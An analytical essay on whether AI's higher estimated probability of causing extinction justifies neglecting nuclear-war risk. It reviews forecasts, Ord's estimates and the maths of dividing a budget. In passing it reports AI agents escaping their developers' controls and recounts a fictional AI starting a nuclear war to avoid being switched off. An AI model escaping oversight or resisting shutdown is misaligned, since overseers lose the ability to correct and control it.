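# Does a greater likelihood justify working on one catastrophic risk and neglecting the others?

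## The argument from likelihood and its premises

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm worldwide. Forecasters often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, so a pandemic that killed 850 million people would count, even if every country recovered within a generation. The possible causes that researchers discuss most include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

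Governments, foundations and individual researchers must decide how to divide limited money and time for preventing catastrophes. According to the likelihood argument, the more probable of two catastrophic risks deserves exclusive attention. People most often apply this argument to AI and nuclear war. They reason that AI is more likely than nuclear war to end humanity, so anyone who wants to prevent human extinction should work on AI alone.

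Loose versions of the argument appear in newspapers. The Cyprus Mail (2022) printed a column that also ran in the South China Morning Post as *Don’t fear nuclear war*, under a headline that listed a killer plague and rogue AI as more likely to end humanity. More careful versions come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Some writers in the movement advise donors to fund AI safety instead of nuclear work, and they support this advice with figures for each risk's probability and for what the world already spends on it.

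The claim that AI is the likelier danger reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. As Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". These warnings are not arguments for neglecting nuclear war. A widely signed 2023 statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", without calling for less attention to other risks. An argument for working only on AI needs further premises besides the probability of catastrophe.

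### The premises

1. Equal stakes: the two catastrophes would be about equally bad.
2. Likelihood: risk A is more probable than risk B.
3. Proportion: the value of work on a risk follows its probability.
4. Separability: one can assess the two risks, and the remedies for them, separately.
5. Conclusion: therefore A deserves exclusive attention.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is the vulnerability of the exposed thing. E × V is therefore the loss if the hazard occurs. If the stakes are equal, this loss is the same for A and B, so the ratio of the two risks equals the ratio of their probabilities. If A is ten times as probable as B, the risk from A is ten times as large.

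That ranks problems by size. To rank actions, a donor also needs to know the fraction f of a risk that the next dollar removes. The good that the dollar does is then f × R. Economists call the good done by the next unit of money or work, given what people already spend, its marginal value. A town with ten fire engines and no smoke alarms may save more lives by spending its next thousand dollars on alarms, however many lives the engines have saved. The premise of proportion holds when f is roughly the same for both risks, or at least differs by less than the probabilities do. When A is ten times as probable as B, the next dollar does more good on B only if it removes more than ten times as large a fraction of B.

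The case for concentration gets much of its force from large differences in likelihood. A tenfold difference in f is easy to imagine. But estimates of the yearly chance that nuclear war causes extinction go as low as a few in a trillion, and if the chance is that small, hardly any difference in f would justify nuclear work as a way of preventing extinction. It remains open whether such a low estimate is credible and whether extinction is the only outcome that should count.

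#### Equal stakes

The premise of equal stakes is stricter than the argument needs, since it is enough for A to be at least as bad as B. Many people who put AI first think an AI catastrophe would be much worse than a nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while an AI that had seized control might leave nobody, or nobody free to rebuild. If that is right, the higher stakes are a reason to put AI first in addition to its higher probability.

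How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors depends on what one thinks the future is worth. According to the Cyprus Mail column, an all-out nuclear war, unlike a designed plague, probably could not kill everyone, though the difference between a 99 percent wipeout and a complete one means little to the people who die. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, the difference is enormous, because all later generations would descend from the surviving one percent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the verdict is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly tie an outcome's badness to its being bad for particular people. It is also less clear for those who give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness. Someone with either view could accept every probability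 in the argument and still doubt that risks should be compared by how likely they are to cause extinction.

Extinction is only part of what worries people in this field. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level, after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. A comparison restricted to extinction leaves out the failure to recover in the case of nuclear war and permanent totalitarian control in the case of AI. Greaves also observes that people living just after a takeover could not be sure it would last. A probability of existential catastrophe therefore always includes a guess about recovery as well as a guess about the event.

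The two dangers may also differ in how they unfold. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns against equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It says nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, is a closer parallel. A harm that spreads slowly and indirectly leaves chances to respond that a missile strike does not, and this affects both how bad the outcome is and what money can do about it.

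#### Likelihood

Hubinger's estimate covers only AI. Ranking AI above nuclear war also requires an estimate for nuclear war that covers the same outcome over the same period. Public statements often aren't comparable in this way. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Unlike Hubinger's estimate, this warning gives no percentage, and irreversible loss of control is a broader category than extinction. Ball argues that the real problem with such claims is their framing, which the AI industry has supplied, rather than their numbers. This objection is a reason to ask where an estimate comes from, but it doesn't provide a lower estimate.

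#### Separability

Two risks interact when the chance or the damage of one depends on the other. For example, Shulman (2020) argues in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* that states that fire their whole nuclear arsenals are also much more likely to release pandemic bioweapons and drone swarms, and that future versions of these weapons might together kill everyone where nuclear weapons alone would not. Someone who estimates the risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics separately may miss this outcome in both estimates.

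The newspaper column shows how easily the premise can be adopted without notice. It opens with the story of the *Terminator* films, in which an AI starts a nuclear war to stop people from switching it off. The columnist then drops the story because it has "too many moving parts" and compares a nuclear war with a plague instead. This simplifies the comparison but removes the one case in which AI and nuclear war are parts of the same catastrophe.

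Remedies can overlap too. If a measure against nuclear war also makes an AI catastrophe less likely, a calculation that counts only the nuclear benefit undervalues it. Similarly, a calculation that counts only the benefit for A can overvalue a measure that makes B worse. These interactions don't always count against concentrating on one risk, since work on A might turn out to be the most efficient way to reduce B. But they do mean that comparing the two probabilities isn't enough to settle the matter.

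### Three readings of the conclusion

"A deserves exclusive attention" could be a claim about everyone's resources, about one donor's next dollar, or about how large a share B should get. People switch between these claims, but each needs quite different support.

In its strongest form, the argument concludes that nobody should spend anything on B. Defending this requires showing that A would be a better use of even the last dollar now spent on B. The conclusion also creates a problem for the probabilities, because any estimate of the chance of nuclear war is for a world in which diplomats negotiate over arsenals and officers check an alarm before acting on it. If all these people left to work on AI, the estimate would no longer apply.

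A private donor can justify concentrating on one risk far more easily. Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that people who care only about the recipients, and whose gifts are small next to the charities' budgets, should give everything to a single charity. Suppose you give $100 to CARE, an aid agency, because you judge it worthier than a cancer charity. Your gift has barely changed CARE's needs, so the same judgment applies to your next $100. This is a good argument, and people who split their donations out of a vague sense of balance should take it seriously. But it starts from a judgment about which gift does more good, and comparing probabilities is not enough to make that judgment. It also takes everyone else's giving as fixed, and the donor can leave nuclear war out because other people are paying for work on it.

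The argument is weaker for larger donors. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a donor who maximises expected value has strong initial reasons to choose one charity. But it notes that when the gift is very large or the charity very small, returns diminish until that charity is no longer the best option. This applies to a foundation that supplies a good part of a field's budget, and nearly always to a government.

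On the mildest reading, B gets a smaller share than A, or a smaller share than it gets now. To defend this, one needs to show only that some money would do more good if it moved from B to A, not that this would stay true until all of it had moved. Many people who reject the likelihood argument could agree to that much, and a large difference in probability is some evidence for it. Someone who defends the smaller share and then advises a government to close its programme on nuclear risk needs further evidence for that advice.

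### The argument in the other direction

The same form of argument would favour work on nuclear war over AI if nuclear war were the likelier catastrophe. In February 2022, just after Russia had put its nuclear forces on alert, the economist Tyler Cowen compared the two risks in Marginal Revolution's *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* (2022) and found nuclear war the greater one "by far". Cowen reasoned that nuclear weapons already work and could be used without any further invention, and that even a low chance of error adds up if crises recur over centuries with a growing number of nuclear powers. Claims about AI, by contrast, depended on forecasts of technical progress that Cowen was unwilling to take for granted. AI's progress since then has weakened that last point, but the points about nuclear weapons still hold. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off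 Humans?* likewise treats pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI.

A second reversal compares two dangers from AI. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the 2023 statement on extinction in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, an essay on the website of the AI organisation fast.ai. They wrote that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and at a much earlier stage. The stakes are equal almost by definition, since the harm is the same and only the culprit changes. This makes it a cleaner comparison of likelihoods than the one between AI and nuclear war.

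The essay also gives reasons other than likelihood. Lazar and colleagues add that people can reduce present risks from AI now, without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. They also deny separability, arguing that rules written with rogue AI in mind could entrench the companies that proposed them. In their view, this would worsen the more likely danger that the people who control the technology use it to gather wealth and power. Their conclusion is close to the mildest reading. They say the more urgent risks should come first, and extreme future risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it.

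Part of their case depended on when they made it. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off, and added that company leaders who believed otherwise should shut down their data centres. By September 2026 Hubinger was speaking of the coming decade and Christiano of the very near term, so urgency is no longer as clear a reason to prioritise other risks over rogue AI.

Writers still make this comparison. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less worried about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another. Benthall repeats the common objection that the far likelier harms are mundane, and asks what could count as "similarly bad" to extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that the constant focus on extinction has made matters worse. Arguments from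 mundane harms have a weakness that the fast.ai comparison mostly avoids. Mundane harms are nearly always more probable than extreme ones. A house fire is likelier than a pandemic, but no health ministry would disband its pandemic team for that reason. Unless the stakes are roughly equal, ranking risks by likelihood would take attention away from every extreme risk, including AI. People who put AI first therefore need the premise of roughly equal stakes as much as their critics do.

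Of the three fast.ai authors, Arvind Narayanan has since written most directly on the subject, together with Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and resists treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their controls, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, called preventing such incidents urgent but denied that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described AI as transformative but expected the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, the effort to make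 AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and society's resilience, which they call the most neglected part. Neither Lazar nor Howard co-wrote these later pieces, so they show only how Narayanan's thinking has developed. He now takes loss of control more seriously than in 2023, but favours spreading the effort across several defences.

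## What rankings of catastrophic risks measure

People who say that AI is more likely than nuclear war to end humanity usually rely, often at second hand, on one of a few published sets of estimates. The best known is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, which estimates the chance that various hazards will each cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord recalled the figures in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, as 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 for all risks together. By these estimates, unaligned AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

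These are one person's judgments, most of them rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Ord warns in the table's caption that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an essay published soon after the book, calls that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject and says that even someone who had studied it for a decade might not know the right order of magnitude.

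The essay also raises the question of what belongs in each row. Ord didn't define "unaligned AI" precisely. The row might cover only systems that pursue goals of their own, or also systems that obey a malicious owner, make disastrous mistakes while trying to help, or destabilise the nuclear balance as a side effect. If an AI system upset that balance and a war followed, the war could be counted in the AI row or the nuclear row, and the choice would change the ranking without changing the danger.

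Two other rows are awkward for the likelihood argument. Ord gave a 1 in 30 chance to human-made risks that nobody has foreseen, and 1 in 50 to a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. A donor who followed the argument literally would favor unidentified dangers over nuclear war by more than thirty to one. That may not be absurd, since governments could get better at noticing and handling new threats of any kind. But the case for paying them to do so would depend on what the money achieved, which Ord's figures don't measure.

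In the 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen, the risk from climate change had fallen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. Ord gave no new numbers because the changes were small relative to the coarse rounding of the original estimates. Ord thought the nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in 2026. Ord expected stockpiles to grow. The original estimate for nuclear war was 1 in 1,000, partly because scientists knew of no way for an all-out war with existing arsenals to kill everyone, which is less reassuring if arsenals grow.

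Ord thought that competition between large companies had increased the risk from AI and that governments' new interest had reduced it. He also found the shift to language models somewhat reassuring, because they are not inherently agents and so the old scenario of an AI scheming to seize control no longer applied directly. The shift is less reassuring now that companies build agents out of language models and some of those agents have escaped their developers' controls.

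The talk usefully distinguishes two reasons an estimate can fall. People may have reduced the danger, as they did by keeping carbon emissions lower than they would otherwise have been. Or new evidence may show that the danger was always smaller than estimated, as when climate scientists narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon. Both look the same in a table, but a donor should treat them differently, because a reduction people brought about may last only as long as they keep working on it.

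### How the order depends on the outcome

Ord's table covers the broad category of existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about more precisely defined outcomes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 and reported in 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives to predict well and to give reasons that improved other people's predictions.

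The two groups were still far apart after the discussion. In the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gives a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gives 9 percent and 1 percent. The groups disagree more about extinction, where their estimates differ by a factor of six, than about catastrophe, where they differ by a factor of about two.

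Whether the tournament's superforecasters ranked AI or nuclear war as the likelier risk depended on the outcome. For a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, their median forecast was 4 percent for nuclear war and about 2 percent for AI. For extinction, it was 0.4 percent for AI and 0.074 percent for nuclear war. Dividing one median by another is rough, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about one AI catastrophe in five to kill everyone, compared with only about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty. The same people made both sets of forecasts at the same time and with the same method, yet the likelihood argument would favor working only on nuclear war if the outcome is catastrophe and only on AI if it is extinction.

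Specialists gave AI a higher probability than nuclear war of causing a catastrophe (12 percent against 8) and of causing extinction (3 percent against about 0.5). But AI specialists judged AI and nuclear specialists judged nuclear war, so part of the gap could come from one group being more pessimistic than the other. The superforecasters' figures are better suited to a ranking, even if they are too high or too low overall, because the same people judged both risks.

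Nuclear war looks even more threatening when other outcomes are measured. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* models the survival of civilisations from the record of nuclear close calls. It estimates a yearly hazard of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for a civilisation with its nuclear forces on high alert. At those rates, the median civilisation would last between 70 and 700 years. In the model, the hazard appears to have fallen substantially after the Cold War, but too little time has passed to say by how much. These figures are for the end of a technological civilisation, so they cannot be used to test a low estimate for extinction.

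In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published an assessment of 17 threats to health this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission found two of them had "extinction potential" before 2100. These were malicious use of AI, including to create bioweapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. The commission set aside asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and the danger is too hard to quantify.

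The *Lancet* commission didn't poll a new panel for its estimates of extinction risk. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces them to the 2022 tournament, including the 0.4 percent that superforecasters gave for AI and the 3 percent that AI specialists gave. Anyone who cites the tournament and the commission as two sources is counting the same forecasts twice. The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anderson notes that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is over three times what the specialists gave for the whole century.

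The commission measured the other 15 threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. This measure has little to do with the chance of a disaster. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the figure for each threat is the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario from 2025 to 2100. Obesity ranks first at 23.1 billion DALYs, which Dockrill equates to about 46 COVID-19 pandemics, while naturally occurring pandemics are further down the list.

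A donor would learn more from this measure than from a probability alone, because it estimates how much harm better policy could prevent, though not what that policy would cost. It also shows how much a ranking depends on its categories. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the commission would count the deaths under AI, because its pandemic category covers only natural pandemics. The burdens also can't simply be added together, because one person's ill health may count towards several threats.

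### A yearly chance of 5.93 in a trillion

Some of the strongest support for putting AI first comes from an early 2024 estimate that the yearly chance of nuclear war causing human extinction is 5.93 in a trillion. The calculation begins by multiplying three probabilities. Its author concludes that donors who want to reduce extinction risk should fund work on AI instead.

1. The chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war in a given year is 1.31 percent. This comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a 29 percent chance of such a detonation before 2050. It is close to the historical rate of one year in 79.
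2. If that happens, there is a 4.22 percent chance that the world can't produce enough food, even if people share it equally, eat the crops now fed to livestock and waste nothing at home. The author simulated how many weapons would hit cities and how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The threshold for famine was about 84 million tonnes.
3. If food runs short in this way, the chance of extinction is one in a million.

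The product is 0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10⁻⁶, or about 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. The author then combines it with a much lower figure, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, which extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars to a war that kills everyone. The final estimate is the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product:

√(6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 5.93 × 10⁻¹²

The first step is reasonable. The second is very uncertain, since the two studies behind it differ by a factor of nearly 70 on how much soot an explosion of a given size would produce, but the simulation allows for this. The third step is much weaker. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so one in a million is roughly the chance that one dies out in an ordinary year. Using that figure for the aftermath of a nuclear war assumes that a worldwide famine makes extinction no more likely than usual.

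There are separate reasons to expect survivors. Food would be unequally distributed, so some people would have enough even if the average was too low to live on. One study found that Australia's output of major crops and fish could rise during a nuclear winter. These are good reasons to think extinction improbable, but they don't support the specific estimate of one in a million. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. That is ten to a hundred times higher, though his guess was for a more severe winter.

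The result also depends on the type of average used. The ordinary average of the two estimates is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 47 times the geometric mean. Someone who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, because it is the overall probability their beliefs imply.

The author guesses that the yearly extinction risk from AI is 1 in 100,000, about 1.7 million times the nuclear figure. He or she starts from the same mammalian lifespan and multiplies the result by 10 to allow for what is particular to AI. The rest of the ratio comes from the nuclear estimate, which is lower by a factor of about 1,800 because it applies the mammalian rate only in years when a nuclear war causes famine, and by a further factor of 93 because it is averaged with the history of past wars. Most of the ratio therefore reflects how the author set up the calculation, and very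 little of it reflects evidence about AI.

The author concedes that we should be sceptical of any model that produces such a tiny estimate, since most of the real risk may then come from the model being wrong. The author replies that history makes extinction through war look astronomically unlikely, and that unknown factors could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But an estimate this close to zero has almost no room to fall. If there is one chance in a thousand that the model is badly mistaken and the true yearly risk is one in a million, that possibility alone adds one in a billion to the yearly risk, about 170 times the original estimate.

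Ord's nuclear figure is far higher, and he explained part of the reason in an online exchange with the person who made the calculation. For nuclear war, supervolcanoes and many other hazards, Ord assumed that a collapse of civilisation was roughly ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90 percent chance of recovery. If the chance of direct extinction is p, the chance of a permanent collapse is then 10p × 0.1, which is also p. Counting permanent collapse therefore roughly doubled several of his estimates. Without it, the chance of direct extinction from nuclear war is about 1 in 2,000 per century, or 5 in a million per year. That is still 843,000 times the 2024 estimate, so most of the disagreement is about whether a war could kill everyone, rather than whether civilisation would recover from a collapse.

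Ord added that the table leaves out the role of these hazards as risk factors, meaning their effect on the chance of other catastrophes. For example, living on the brink of nuclear war might raise the overall danger even if no war broke out, and the 1 in 1,000 estimate doesn't include that increase.

Another participant thought that Ord had paid too little attention to indirect damage. For this critic, the main danger was that survivors would rebuild with fewer easily accessible resources, develop more slowly, and so spend much longer at the stage when a civilisation can destroy itself. Ord replied that rebuilding would probably be easier and faster the second time. The critic answered that inherited blueprints would take survivors only as far as their predecessors had got, that many modern technologies depend on cheap materials that might no longer exist, and that each further collapse would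 use up more resources.

Nobody can settle from experience how likely recovery from a collapse is. If the chance were 50 percent instead of 90, the indirect route would contribute 5p instead of p. The total would triple, and most of the existential risk from nuclear war would be indirect. But the 2024 calculation comes from an author who expects full recovery from almost any collapse, and who even doubts that extinction through nuclear war would usually be an existential catastrophe, since another intelligent species would have about a billion years to evolve.

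### How much error a ranking can survive

Such wide disagreement is normal in this field. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Some estimates were for extinction, some were for lesser catastrophes, and others did not specify how severe the event would be. Two groups of researchers had used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also point out that nobody can find an event that would have killed everyone in the historical record, however probable it was, because nobody would have survived to look.

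They favour structured methods for gathering the judgments of many experts. The tournament was an ambitious attempt at this, but it didn't produce agreement. In a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

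The forecasters' record also can't show which group to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had been resolved, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their similar accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0.4 percent to 3 percent for extinction from AI. Because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, even a clear difference between the groups would only have shown which was better at predicting events a few years away.

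A ranking can still be right when the estimates in it are wrong. If all of Ord's estimates are ten times too high, their order stays the same. The order can be wrong only if the errors differ between hazards, and there is good reason to expect that they do. Estimates for nuclear war draw on eight decades of history and on climate models, whereas estimates for AI depend mainly on arguments about systems that don't yet exist. The last column of the table below shows how large the errors would have to be to make the risks from AI and nuclear war equal, if one estimate were too high and the other too low by the same factor.

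| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk | Error in each figure that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 times |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 0.074% | about 5 | 2.3 times |
| Superforecasters | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | about 2% | 4% | about 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 2024 calculation | Extinction in a given year | 1 in 100,000 | 5.93 in a trillion | 1.7 million | 1,300 times |

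Ord's ranking would barely hold if his estimates were off by a factor of ten, and much smaller errors could change the superforecasters' rankings. The 2024 ranking seems safe from such errors only if both of its figures come from the same author, who rates extinction from AI 1.7 million times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, which equals the 2024 author's figure for AI. Replacing the 2024 nuclear figure with this other respectable estimate therefore removes the gap.

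The estimates agree that AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, which is modest evidence for the likelihood premise if extinction is the outcome that counts. But they differ on how much more likely, and the argument for working only on the likelier risk depends on the size of that gap. A difference in what the next dollar achieves could easily outweigh a fivefold gap in likelihood, but almost never a millionfold one.

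## From probability to marginal value

To test the premise of proportion, a donor must estimate what fraction of each risk the next dollar would remove, and nobody can measure this directly for an event that has never happened. Effective altruists usually break the estimate into parts, using a formula first devised by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives careers advice, sets out the parts as three ratios:

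1. Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
2. Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
3. Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When a donor multiplies the ratios together, the percentage of the problem solved cancels, and so does the percentage increase in resources. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is marginal value.

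Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and people spend $100 million a year to prevent it. Solving 1 percent of the problem would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points. An extra $1 million would increase spending by 1 percent. If each 1 percent increase in spending solves 0.1 percent of the problem, that million lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 percentage points.

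In this calculation, probability counts only toward importance. The other two ratios multiply to give the fraction of the risk that the next dollar removes, and a high probability is not evidence of how large that fraction is.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula's middle terms cancel, so replacing them with any other quantity would give the same answer. The algebra is right, and the formula becomes informative only with an assumption about how returns change as spending grows. The usual assumption is that tractability stays constant, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem.

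### Spending in proportion to risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord asked how the world as a whole should divide its spending among existential risks. Under his Principle of Proportionality, it should spend on each risk in proportion to that risk's share of the total, provided the risks are equally tractable or nobody has any idea which is more tractable. By Ord's estimates, work on unaligned AI would then get a hundred dollars for every dollar spent on preventing nuclear war, so the less likely risk would still receive some funding.

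Ord credited the principle to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in an endnote, but didn't argue for it. In 2022, four critics of the chapter traced the principle to a 2014 essay in which Cotton-Barratt discussed how to divide work among research problems. He conjectured that if people know how much each solution would be worth but not how hard each problem is, they should work on all the problems at once, with resources proportional to the benefits. He saw no easy way to analyse the idea and offered no proof.

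The critics pointed out this gap and also complained that Ord had put great effort into estimating probabilities but hardly any into tractability, which he admitted mattered. They suggested in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* that if nobody knows which risks are tractable, a substantial part of the money should perhaps go to finding out.

With constant tractability, though, the proof is short. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, x the amount spent on preventing it, and k its tractability. Each 1 percent increase in x removes k percent of the risk, so the total amount removed grows in line with

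k × p × log x

The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

k × p ÷ x

If the next dollar would do more good on risk A than on risk B, moving a dollar from B to A is an improvement. The best split is therefore the one at which no such move helps:

k × p(A) ÷ x(A) = k × p(B) ÷ x(B)

The two k's cancel, leaving x(A) ÷ x(B) = p(A) ÷ p(B), which is Ord's principle. It also applies when someone has no idea which risk is more tractable, because they should then use the same expected value of k for both.

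With Ord's figures of 10 percent for AI and 0.1 percent for nuclear war, the best split of a billion-dollar budget is about $990 million for AI and $10 million for nuclear war. If a planner allots only $1 million to nuclear war, moving another $8.9 million from AI to nuclear war would remove about two and a half times as much nuclear risk as it added in AI risk.

However, that move would increase the total risk removed by only about 0.2 percent, counting from a starting point of $1 million on each risk. Calling the nuclear budget a rounding error is therefore nearly right if AI is a hundred times as dangerous. The superforecasters' figures for extinction, 0.4 percent for AI and 0.074 percent for nuclear war, give a split of about $844 million to $156 million. In that case, a planner who gave nuclear war only $1 million would miss about a tenth of the possible reduction in risk.

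### How fast returns diminish

The proportional split depends on logarithmic returns, under which doubling the spending on a risk halves the value of the next dollar. A more general rule makes that value proportional to p ÷ x^η, where a higher η (the Greek letter eta) means that returns diminish faster. Setting the two marginal values equal, as before, gives

x(A) ÷ x(B) = (p(A) ÷ p(B))^(1/η)

Returns are logarithmic when η = 1. If risk removed grows with the square root of spending, η is 0.5 and the budget should be split in proportion to the squares of the probabilities. A hundredfold difference in likelihood then justifies a split of 10,000 to 1. If returns are linear, η is zero, each dollar removes as much risk as the last, and the whole budget should go to the likelier risk. The table shows how much of a billion dollars the less likely risk should get.

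| η | Each doubling of spending divides the value of the next dollar by | Less likely risk's share, 10% against 0.1% | Less likely risk's share, 0.4% against 0.074% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $91 million | $301 million |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 2 | $9.9 million | $156 million |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.41 | $100,000 | $33 million |
| 0.375 | 1.30 | $4,600 | $11 million |
| 0 (linear) | 1 | nothing | nothing |

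The choice of η can thus matter more than the probabilities, but there is little empirical evidence about its value for catastrophic risks.

Cotton-Barratt argues for logarithmic returns by considering a field with many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others. If there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and the harder ones are worth no more on average, then each level of difficulty takes ten times the resources of the one before and brings the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore produces the same amount of progress.

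Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. In one of his spreadsheet models, people work on 100 problems at once, each 5 percent harder than the last. When total resources rise from 1,000 units to 2,000, with most of the problems already solved, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of about 1.4, almost exactly as it would under square-root returns. But Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields run out of problems this way, since research usually raises new questions.

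*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, relates η to the supply of worthwhile projects. If a funder can spend ten times as much money by accepting projects a tenth as cost-effective as before, returns are logarithmic. If the funder can spend a hundred times as much, returns follow the square root of spending. The essay reports that Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns by default for grants in general, but used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities. At that value, accepting projects a tenth as cost-effective would let a funder spend about 460 times as much.

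In a reply to the essay, Cotton-Barratt still favoured the logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but thought there might be lots of mediocre research for funders to pay for. The case for concentrating on AI is therefore stronger the more unfunded AI safety projects there are that are nearly as good as the funded ones.

#### When one risk should get everything

Spending the whole budget on risk A is optimal if, even after that, another dollar would do more good on A than the first dollar would on B. With linear returns, any difference in probability is enough to meet this condition. With purely logarithmic returns the condition is never met, but only because the formula implausibly makes the first dollar spent on an unfunded risk infinitely valuable.

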